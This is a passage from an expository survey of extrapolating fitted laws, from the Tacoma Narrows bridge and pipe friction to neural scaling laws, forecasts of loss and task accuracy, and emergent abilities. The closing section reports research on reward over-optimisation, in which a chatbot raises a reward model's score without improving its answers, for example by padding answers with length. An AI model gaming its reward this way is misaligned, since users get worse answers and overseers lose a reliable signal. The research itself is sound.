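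A steady sideways force appears nowhere in this equation. More accurate measurements of wind pressure, or more of them, would have improved the design rule without bringing anyone closer to the failure. (The popular explanation, that whirls of air shed by the deck happened to match its natural frequency, doesn't fit the numbers. At that wind speed the deck would have shed them about once a second, roughly five times too fast.)

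### Pipe friction in the Superpipe

Prandtl's logarithmic law for smooth pipes, with the constants from Nikuradse's measurements, is

1/√λ = 2.0 log(Re√λ) − 0.8

Nikuradse's data stopped at a Reynolds number of about 3.2 million. In the 1990s Mark Zagarola and Alexander Smits at Princeton built the Superpipe to go further. It was a very smooth pipe 13 centimetres across, filled with air at up to nearly 190 times atmospheric pressure. Compressing air makes it denser but hardly more viscous, so its kinematic viscosity falls and the Reynolds number rises. Zagarola and Smits reached 35 million, which at ordinary pressure would have required air moving at about 4 kilometres per second.

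Later analysis of the Princeton measurements gave slightly different constants, 1.930 and 0.537. At a Reynolds number of 35 million, ten times the upper limit of the range in which Prandtl's law was fitted, the new constants give a friction factor of 0.0070. Prandtl's law gives 0.0068, which is about 3 per cent too low.

Blasius's formula did much worse when extrapolated by the same factor. Its usual upper limit is a Reynolds number of 100,000, and at a million it is about 15 per cent too low. An engineer in the 1920s could not have seen this from the quality of the fit, because Blasius's formula and Prandtl's nearly coincide at 100,000 and diverge only at higher Reynolds numbers.

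The flow in the Superpipe stayed turbulent throughout the extended range, and the walls were smooth enough for their roughness to matter little, so no new process took over. Even slight roughness can matter at such high Reynolds numbers. A commercial steel pipe 10 centimetres across, with bumps about 0.045 millimetres high, would have a friction factor of about 0.016 at the same Reynolds number, more than twice what Prandtl's smooth-pipe law gives. Engineers know this because Nikuradse also tested pipes that he had roughened with sand. If he had tested only smooth pipes, they might have trusted the law in pipes too rough for it.

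### Causes and warnings

These cases show four causes of failure, and engineers could have looked for each in a different place.

| Cause | Example | Where a warning could be found |
|---|---|---|
| Change of regime | Softening and new compounds in hot steel | In specimens from the longest tests |
| Variable that hardly changed in the tests | Depth of concrete beams | In the list of test conditions |
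| Several formulas that fit equally well | The three fits to Grade 91 | By fitting more than one formula |
| Failure outside the measured quantity | Twisting of the Tacoma Narrows deck | In other structures and in scale models |

The concrete problem was the easiest to foresee, because a designer planning a slab 60 inches deep could compare that depth with the depths of the tested beams. The problem of pipe roughness is harder to foresee, because an engineer has to suspect that roughness matters before she records it.

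A disagreement between formulas is also easy to discover. ECCC now expects an independent second assessment of the same data, and ECCC's *The Post Assessment Tests (PATs)* sets out further checks. The curves for different temperatures must not cross or turn back. In another check, the assessor randomly removes half of the results between a tenth of the longest life and the longest life, then refits the formula. The predicted strengths should change by less than about 10 per cent. This shows whether the prediction depends on a few long tests, but it can't reveal a change that begins after the longest test has ended. The correction to Grade 91 was also only about 10 per cent.

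A change of regime may show up in other measurements before it has much effect on the fitted quantity. For Grade 91, Kimura and colleagues measured how much specimens narrowed before they broke. Between 600 and 675 °C, the loss of cross-section was over 80 per cent in many tests of up to 10,000 hours, but in long tests it dropped sharply, to less than 20 per cent in the worst case at 650 °C, because the steel had become much more brittle. An assessor who looked only at the time to rupture would have missed this. The strengths in ECCC's assessment are also for plain metal, whereas the leaks in Japan occurred at welds, so those strengths did not cover part of the creep problem.

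The warnings about the Tacoma Narrows bridge came from outside the design rules. Wind had shaken suspension bridges to pieces in the nineteenth century, including the one at Wheeling in 1854, and aeronautical engineers already knew that air could make a wing oscillate until it broke. The deck's width was 1/72 of the span, compared with 1/47 for the Golden Gate Bridge, so the design was also well outside experience. The deck began to heave while workers were still building it. Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington was testing models of the bridge in the months before the collapse. He had just proposed cutting holes in the girders or covering them with curved plates, but the bridge fell before anyone could do either. Engineers tested its replacement in a wind tunnel and gave it open trusses 33 feet deep.

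## What do neural scaling laws say, and how are they fitted?

A company can usually afford to train its largest language model only once, and it has to choose the number of parameters and the amount of text in advance. Its engineers therefore extrapolate from cheaper tests, as the designers of steam pipes do.

To make a neural scaling law, a researcher trains many small models. For each one she records the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the final loss L. She picks a formula with a few unknown constants and adjusts them until it matches the recorded losses. Then she uses the formula to choose N and D for the large model. Training compute C follows from the other two, since training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

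C ≈ 6ND

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their loss followed a power law in whichever quantity was in short supply. For models with plenty of text it was

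L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

and for large models with limited text it was

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

The first formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a model with a billion parameters, and each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. A similar formula for compute has an exponent of only 0.050, so lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes about 1.8 times as much compute.

The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. One curve in N covered most network shapes, whereas Durand and Lesley had needed a separate curve for every shape of propeller. The large constants in the numerators depend on how the researcher splits text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attached no fundamental meaning to them.

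They also combined the two laws into one formula for N and D. They had some theoretical reasons for its form but considered its good fit the most important justification. The formula failed only for the smallest data set, about 20 million tokens, which they thought might be in a different regime. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by only about 0.02.

None of these power laws can hold indefinitely, because they all approach a loss of zero, which would require predicting text perfectly. That is impossible because a writer often has several reasonable choices for the next word. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the curves must eventually flatten, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data.

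### Dividing compute between size and text

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a company with ten times more compute than before should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models and stopping well before they had finished improving, because larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since doubling the text lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters does. But the exponent for text came from models trained repeatedly on a limited collection until they stopped improving, whereas the advice applies when text is plentiful and the question is how long to train.

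Developers largely did this. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. In 2022 a group at DeepMind concluded that such models were much too large for their compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division in three ways:

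1. They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes within each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size.
3. They fitted one formula for the loss to all the runs.

The best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, so parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a company should increase each by a factor of about three. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used about as much compute as Gopher and did better on nearly every test. (The two also differed in their optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, so the comparison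 wasn't perfectly clean.)

The formula in the third approach was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.693, A at 406.4, α at 0.339, B at 410.7 and β at 0.285. For Gopher the second and third terms are 0.053 and 0.221, which makes the predicted loss 1.97. Gopher was trained on too little text for its number of parameters. For Chinchilla the terms are 0.085 and 0.142, and the predicted loss is 1.92.

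At the best division of a fixed budget, using 1 per cent more parameters and 1 per cent less text leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combined with C = 6ND, the loss formula makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), which gives the exponent of 0.46. The calculation counts only training compute. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

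### Why the advice changed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues partly because of the training settings used in 2020. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, gradually during a run, and this reduces the loss further near the end. Kaplan and colleagues had planned their runs for about 130 billion tokens, so the learning rate was still high after 10 billion. A loss measured at that point was worse than that of a model whose schedule had ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters. The best model size seems to follow a slightly curved line on logarithmic axes, so an exponent fitted to small models may not hold for large ones.

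Two reanalyses in 2024 gave other causes for the disagreement, according to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026). Pearce and Song traced it to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, and Porian and colleagues traced it to the compute of the network's last layer, the warmup and the tuning of the optimiser.

Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings, a table that gives each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary its own list of numbers, out of their parameter count because the results then fell on a cleaner curve. Without the embeddings, a network with 2 layers, each 128 numbers wide, has 0.39 million parameters, and a network with 48 layers, each 1,600 wide, has 1.47 billion. With them, the networks have 7 million and 1.56 billion. The larger network is therefore 3,750 times the size of the smaller one without the embeddings but only 224 times with them, and a power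 law fitted to the count without embeddings can have a much larger exponent. The two counts nearly agree for large models, so the choice mattered only because so many of the models were small.

Warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues normally used 3,000 warmup steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so its training should have ended long before the warmup did. This makes small models seem to need more text than they do, so the estimated need for text grows too slowly with compute. More runs with the same settings wouldn't have revealed the problem, just as more tests on shallow beams wouldn't have revealed the effect of depth.

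According to Videau and colleagues' summary, neither reanalysis attributes the error in the earlier advice to the lowering of the learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had discussed first. Researchers accepted the new advice before they agreed on why the earlier advice was wrong.

### Refitting the 2022 formula

The third approach did not quite agree with the other two. For Gopher's compute, it gave a best size of 40 billion parameters, well below Chinchilla's 70 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to find out why. They reconstructed the results from a published plot that showed each run's loss by colour. The plot had only 256 colours, so they could read each loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs as outliers, which left 240 runs.

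They followed the original fitting procedure. A computer program compares the logarithm of each predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured one, and measures the total error with a formula called the Huber loss. This formula squares errors below about 0.1 per cent but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few unusual runs don't distort the curve. The program then adjusts the five constants step by step to reduce the total error. This search can end at constants that are better than nearby values but not the best overall, so the program repeats it from 4,500 different starting combinations and keeps the best result.

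Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes in the original fit. The first was that the printed paper rounded β to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a typical run on 100 billion tokens, this difference alone makes the third term about 13 per cent too large.

The second mistake was in the fitting program, which stops when another step would barely improve the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors of all the runs instead of adding them up. Dividing by several hundred made every improvement tiny, so the program stopped too early. This also explained why they had reported such a narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 runs. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

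The new fit was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table compares its predictions with those of the original constants.

| Parameters | Tokens | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.83 |

In the first row, which lies well inside the range of the data, the losses given by the unrounded original and the refit differ by less than 0.001. They differ by about 0.05 at the size of Chinchilla, which is beyond the fitted runs, and by 0.11 with both inputs 1,000 times larger. At that scale the second and third terms are close to zero, so most of the gap comes from the difference between the two values of E. The original constants give a loss of 1.72 for a model of that size, whereas the refitted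 constants imply that no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.82.

The refit is also uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B's value, because a larger B with a larger β fits almost as well. But the best division of compute it implies now agrees with the other two approaches. For Gopher's budget, the refitted constants give an optimal model size of about 72 billion parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the 2022 results respond to various changes and also confirmed the advice. The advice was probably less fragile than the constants because two of the three approaches did not use the formula.

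### How many fits are equally good?

The engineers who reassessed Grade 91 steel found that three formulas could match most of the data but give different predictions for long lives. Scaling-law predictions can differ in this way even when everyone uses the same formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to each of four published sets of runs in roughly the usual way. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach the same target loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

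Part of this spread came from poor fitting, because the usual procedure had produced errors 2 to 180 per cent above the smallest possible. Better fitting would not remove the rest. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the smallest possible error, but their estimates of the compute needed differed by a factor of about 75.

They propose a search that doesn't depend on starting values. A program divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates, for each box, a lower bound on the error of any fit inside it. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and divides the others further. The result is the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. Unlike a single curve, this range shows uncertainty about the constants, but it doesn't cover uncertainty about the formula. If the formula is wrong, the true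 loss may lie outside the range.

### Which formula?

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds a term for size to a term for text. It therefore implies that extra text helps every model equally. With the refitted constants, going from 20 to 40 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.08, whether the model has 100 million parameters or 10 billion. Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, checked this by estimating from measured losses how the benefit of extra text changes with model size. They found that larger models gain more from it. Their Skaling law allows for this with one more constant, k:

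L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the 2022 formula. The name combines "scaling" with the k. Kaplan and colleagues' combined formula had a similar exponent outside the bracket.

Videau and colleagues compared the formulas on two collections of training runs, the published Farseer collection of 404 runs and their own collection of 134. They fitted each formula to part of the data and used it to predict the rest. The table gives the average error in per cent.

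| Runs kept out of the fit | 2022 formula, Farseer | Skaling law, Farseer | 2022 formula, Meta | Skaling law, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More text | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Both, far outside the range | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

Within the fitted range, the 2022 formula accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss by a common measure of fit. This close fit did not clearly indicate that the formula would be off by 5 per cent on Meta's largest runs. In a separate test on Farseer, Videau and colleagues fitted the formulas to runs that used little compute and predicted the 112 that used the most. The average error was 2.3 per cent for the 2022 formula and 0.6 per cent for the Skaling law.

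The Skaling law does better in these tests, though the evidence is weakest for the longest extrapolations. The last row of the table is based on seven runs from Farseer and three from Meta, and the improvement on the Farseer runs is slight. On the 2022 measurements, k was closer to 1 and the Skaling law did about as well as the old law.

The data also leave E largely undetermined. On Farseer, E is 0.45 in the 2022 formula and 0.03 in the Skaling law, because the new bracket falls more slowly and can account for some of the loss otherwise assigned to E. Videau and colleagues don't take the low value to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so they could not separate a slowly falling term from a constant. The new law also doesn't settle how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. As budgets grow, the best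 number of tokens per parameter falls in the Farseer data but rises in Meta's.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a much more flexible formula that can include the number of parameters, the amount of text, the number of training steps and settings such as the learning rate all at once. It allows the slope of the curve to change at several points and the loss to rise again, as it does when the learning rate is too high. They report that the formula extrapolates considerably more accurately than others across a varied set of tasks.

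But extra flexibility doesn't always help. Videau and colleagues also tested a formula with nine constants and found it harder to fit and usually less accurate than their own six-constant formula. A formula that allows for a change of slope also needs data that show the change beginning.

In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn that even the form of scaling laws may be an artefact of fits that are too constrained. They cite Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov's *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). A researcher who decides beforehand to fit a power law will get an exponent from almost any smoothly falling curve. Lavie and colleagues add that the exponents can change with how the data is prepared, so they aren't necessarily universal.

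Blasius's power law for pipe friction also fitted its data well, although the exponent isn't really constant. Blasius used an exponent of 1/4. In Prandtl's logarithmic formula, the corresponding slope falls from about 0.26 at a Reynolds number of 10,000 to about 0.15 at ten million.

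## How well have scaling laws predicted larger models?

The best evidence about scaling laws comes from forecasts that developers recorded before the large run finished, when they could not yet adjust a formula to fit the result. These forecasts have been very accurate for loss but mixed for downstream tasks, where some of the successful forecasts are narrower than they seem.

### Forecasts of loss

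The best-known forecast is the one in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company's engineers trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, apparently with no more than 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted

L = aC^b + c

Here b is negative, and c corresponds to E in the 2022 formula. They made the forecast shortly after the large run began and used none of its partial results. They measured the loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. They report that the forecast matched GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy".

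OpenAI gives no figure for the error, however. It also kept the model's size, data and training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The company said it planned to register forecasts of capabilities before future large runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

Forecasts from open training projects are easier to check. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, trained a series called Delphi to test its scaling law. It fitted the law to runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the models, the team registered a forecast for a run of 10²³ FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest fitted run. That model had 25 billion parameters and trained on about 600 billion tokens, and its final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast.

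Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a bad forecast can have a small percentage error. As a rough guide, the refitted 2022 formula predicts a loss of about 2.03 for a model and data set of this size, and about 2.42 for a well-proportioned model with 1/300 of the compute. A forecast of no improvement would therefore have been wrong by 19 per cent. Marin's error of 0.2 per cent is about a hundredth of the change it had to predict, and is equivalent to a difference of roughly 10 per cent in training compute. In absolute terms, the error is also smaller than the 0.02 by which a new random seed changed the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, so luck may have contributed to the forecast's accuracy.

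Marin also avoided the fixed warmup that had distorted the 2020 advice. Its recipe, described in *About Delphi*, adjusts the settings to the length of the run. For example, warmup made up 10 per cent of the steps in the largest run, and doubling the number of tokens lowers the learning rate by about 19 per cent.

The team later forecast the loss of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active at a time. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the registered loss as 2.252 and reports that the run achieved a lower loss. The forecast was therefore too pessimistic, but an error in that direction is harmless for anyone deciding whether to pay for the run.

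### Forecasts of downstream tasks

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write code. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. From models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, the engineers fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. The published plot covers the third-easiest group and shows that GPT-4's performance matched the prediction very closely. OpenAI reports that four of the other five predictions were almost as good, while GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

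The law applies only to problems that every model, including the smallest, solved at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore leaves out the problems that only a large model can solve, which a developer would most like to know about. The law also uses the average of the logarithms of the pass rates rather than the usual average pass rate. If a model passes one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5 per cent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 9.5 per cent.

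The constants also depend on how researchers score the attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests a similar law on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Allowing more attempts raises the exponent from 0.12 to 0.375. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the error by 24 per cent at the lower exponent and by 58 per cent at the higher one.

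In 2024, Meta forecast the accuracy of its Llama 3 models in two steps. Its researchers first used compute to predict a model's loss on the task, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. The small training runs behind the forecast used up to 10²² FLOP and the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, an extrapolation by a factor of 3,800. Meta reported that the forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was only slightly too low.

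The second step required much less extrapolation because Meta also fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models. The largest of those had used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, within a factor of 50 of the target. Marin uses the same two-step method for its task forecasts, but it has to take the S-curve from other developers' models because accuracy stays near chance in Delphi models below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the probabilities of the correct answers improve smoothly.

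In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski et al. (2026) skip the intermediate step and fit accuracy directly to training compute. They experimented with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit, a much shorter extrapolation than Meta's or Marin's.

### How many tasks follow the law?

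The successful forecasts cover few tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined a broader sample, using another group's published results for 46 common tasks. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, the score rose in a nearly straight line with the loss after a transformation such as exponentiation. On the other 28, the score scattered widely, showed no trend, went up and down, followed an S-curve or got worse with scale.

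The 39 per cent figure depends on Lourie and colleagues' judgement of what counts as close, since they give no numerical cut-off. It is also lower than the share of tasks that an engineer could predict by other means, such as extrapolating an S-curve when the data include the bend. The largest model in the sample had only 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have been too hard for all of the models.

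Their other results are more worrying because they concern tasks that seem to follow a law. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second group's experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the first group's results but followed a clean curve in the second's. The groups used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's results showed no trend, but its models covered only a small range of losses.

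The text on which researchers measure the loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text using HellaSwag, a task in which a model chooses the best ending for a short passage. When they used the loss on web pages, both sets of models followed the same curve. When they used the loss on programming code, one collection appeared much better than the other. On another task, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection appeared better.

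The relation between loss and ability is much steadier when the training data don't change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, design or how they split text into tokens. The training data are therefore part of the application domain of a law that converts loss into accuracy. Someone who fits such a law to one developer's models and applies it to another's may be extrapolating without knowing it.

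### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and a slightly better guess at any of them lowers it. Accuracy gives no credit for a slightly better guess. Suppose that a correct answer consists of ten tokens, and that a model gets each of them right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is that probability to the power ten:

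| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

A researcher who tested the first two models on 100 questions would probably see both score zero. She couldn't tell that one was better, so the later rise would surprise her.

Multiple-choice scoring causes a different problem, because the score depends on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than every wrong one. The score can therefore stay the same while the model improves. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10 to 20 per cent and that of the most probable wrong answer rises from 15 to 25 per cent, the model still scores nothing on that question. To predict accuracy, a researcher would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers, which are hard to infer from the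 training loss.

Tests are also short, which makes their scores noisy. HumanEval has 164 problems, so GPT-4's score of 67 per cent has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points from the choice of problems alone. Averaging many tests reduces this noise and usually gives a smoother curve, but it can hide large differences. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and finds that extra compute improves overall performance, but not evenly across, for example, fields of knowledge. An accurate forecast of average performance may therefore be wrong about the field a user cares about.

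### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of language model abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In the GPT-3 family, scores on arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute and then rose sharply. In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came at about 10²³ FLOP.

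Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the scoring. They argued, much as in the table above, that a steady improvement in each token looks sudden if only a perfect answer counts. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth curve. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right choice first.

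Schaeffer and colleagues claim that most reported jumps in language models depend on how researchers measure performance. The sudden drop in the drag of a sphere is different because it appears however an engineer plots it.

Some jumps still appear under better scoring, though. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted scores against training loss instead of compute. On several tasks the models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even under measures that gave partial credit. As Lourie and colleagues note, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found breakthroughs that remained "stubbornly emergent". In their experiments, identical networks trained from different random seeds could split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The odds of landing in the successful group changed gradually with scale, but a researcher who trained only one network at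 each size would see a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about much of the original evidence, but this doesn't make accuracy easy to predict. A user who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with only one wrong digit. The smooth measure helps forecasters only if they can convert it into accuracy, which requires results from models that already succeed some of the time. Meta and Marin used results from other models, but a developer whose model is the first to reach some ability has no such results.

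### Formulas with breaks and forecasts without formulas

One response is to build the jump into the formula. Ethan Caballero and others proposed broken neural scaling laws in 2023, and Caballero and colleagues later extended them to several variables at once. With one input x and one break, the formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is an error or loss. Well below x = d, the part of y above a falls as x^(−c₀). Well above it, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁), and f sets how gradual the change is. If c₀ is 0.05 and c₁ is 0.45, ten times more compute lowers this part by 11 per cent before the break and by 68 per cent after it. Runs that all lie well below the break reveal only the 11 per cent.

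Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, propose using a neural network instead of a formula. They trained the network on records of 144 training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, to learn how scores on 66 tasks typically develop. It takes the task scores from the first 20 per cent of a new run, and the model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

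The neural predictor was wrong by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-curve from loss to accuracy, even though Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the advantage of knowing the true future loss. Broken scaling laws had the same advantage but did worse than the S-curve on six of the ten main tasks. Both formulas had about four times as much error on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. The neural predictor still did best on the unfamiliar families, which included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one that was not a pure transformer.

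About 90 per cent of the improvement remained when Hu and colleagues withheld the token probabilities, so most of it comes from learning how scores develop and from seeing the new run's early results. Because the method relies on those early results, a developer can use it to decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 77 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the S-curve. So far Hu and colleagues have tested it only on tasks in which the model chooses among given answers.

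The predictor also gives a range for each forecast. Its 80 per cent ranges contained the true score 77.6 per cent of the time, close to the intended rate. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) put a range on the scaling law itself. They use a statistical model to predict the loss curves of network sizes that nobody has trained, fit a law to the results and repeat this many times. They have tried this only on small networks, with at most 30 curves in a data set.

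### Reinforcement learning

Developers now spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a trained model attempts problems and a program adjusts its parameters to make successful answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a power law fitted this stage less reliably than an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

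Here R is the pass rate on problems kept out of training, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling it approaches. C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because this made the fit more stable.

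For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The later measurements followed both curves closely.

The nearer the run already was to its ceiling, the easier this test was. Suppose a run starts at a pass rate of 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, an M of 5,000 and a B of 1. The formula gives 0.564 at 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.581 at 100,000, so a forecast of no progress after 50,000 would be off by less than 2 percentage points. Forecasts made early in a run are harder but more useful, because a method that leads at first may have a lower ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues compared recipes, they fitted the formula to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 8,000.

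These forecasts extend a single run, whereas the GPT-4 and Delphi forecasts went from small models to a large one. The constants apply only to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some recipes also became unstable in longer runs, and the curve could not have predicted that instability. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, so a developer can't use a small model's ceiling to predict a large one's.

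## Which behaviours of language models follow fitted laws?

Researchers have also looked for repeatable patterns in the behaviour of language models that they can write as fitted laws. Such a law could help a developer decide how hard to train a chatbot on human ratings, or estimate how often a model will give a dangerous answer once millions of people use it. These laws have worked best for averages over many answers in controlled experiments.

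### Over-optimising a reward

Developers commonly use human feedback to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to score highly with the reward model. Since the reward model only approximates people's preferences, too much adjustment can raise the score without improving the answers, which researchers call over-optimisation. For example, if good answers in the comparisons tended to be long, the chatbot may learn to write long answers whether or not they are good.

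Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, which avoided paying people for every comparison. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and scored them with the large one, treating its score as the true reward.

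They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The gain in true reward, R, followed a different formula for each:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

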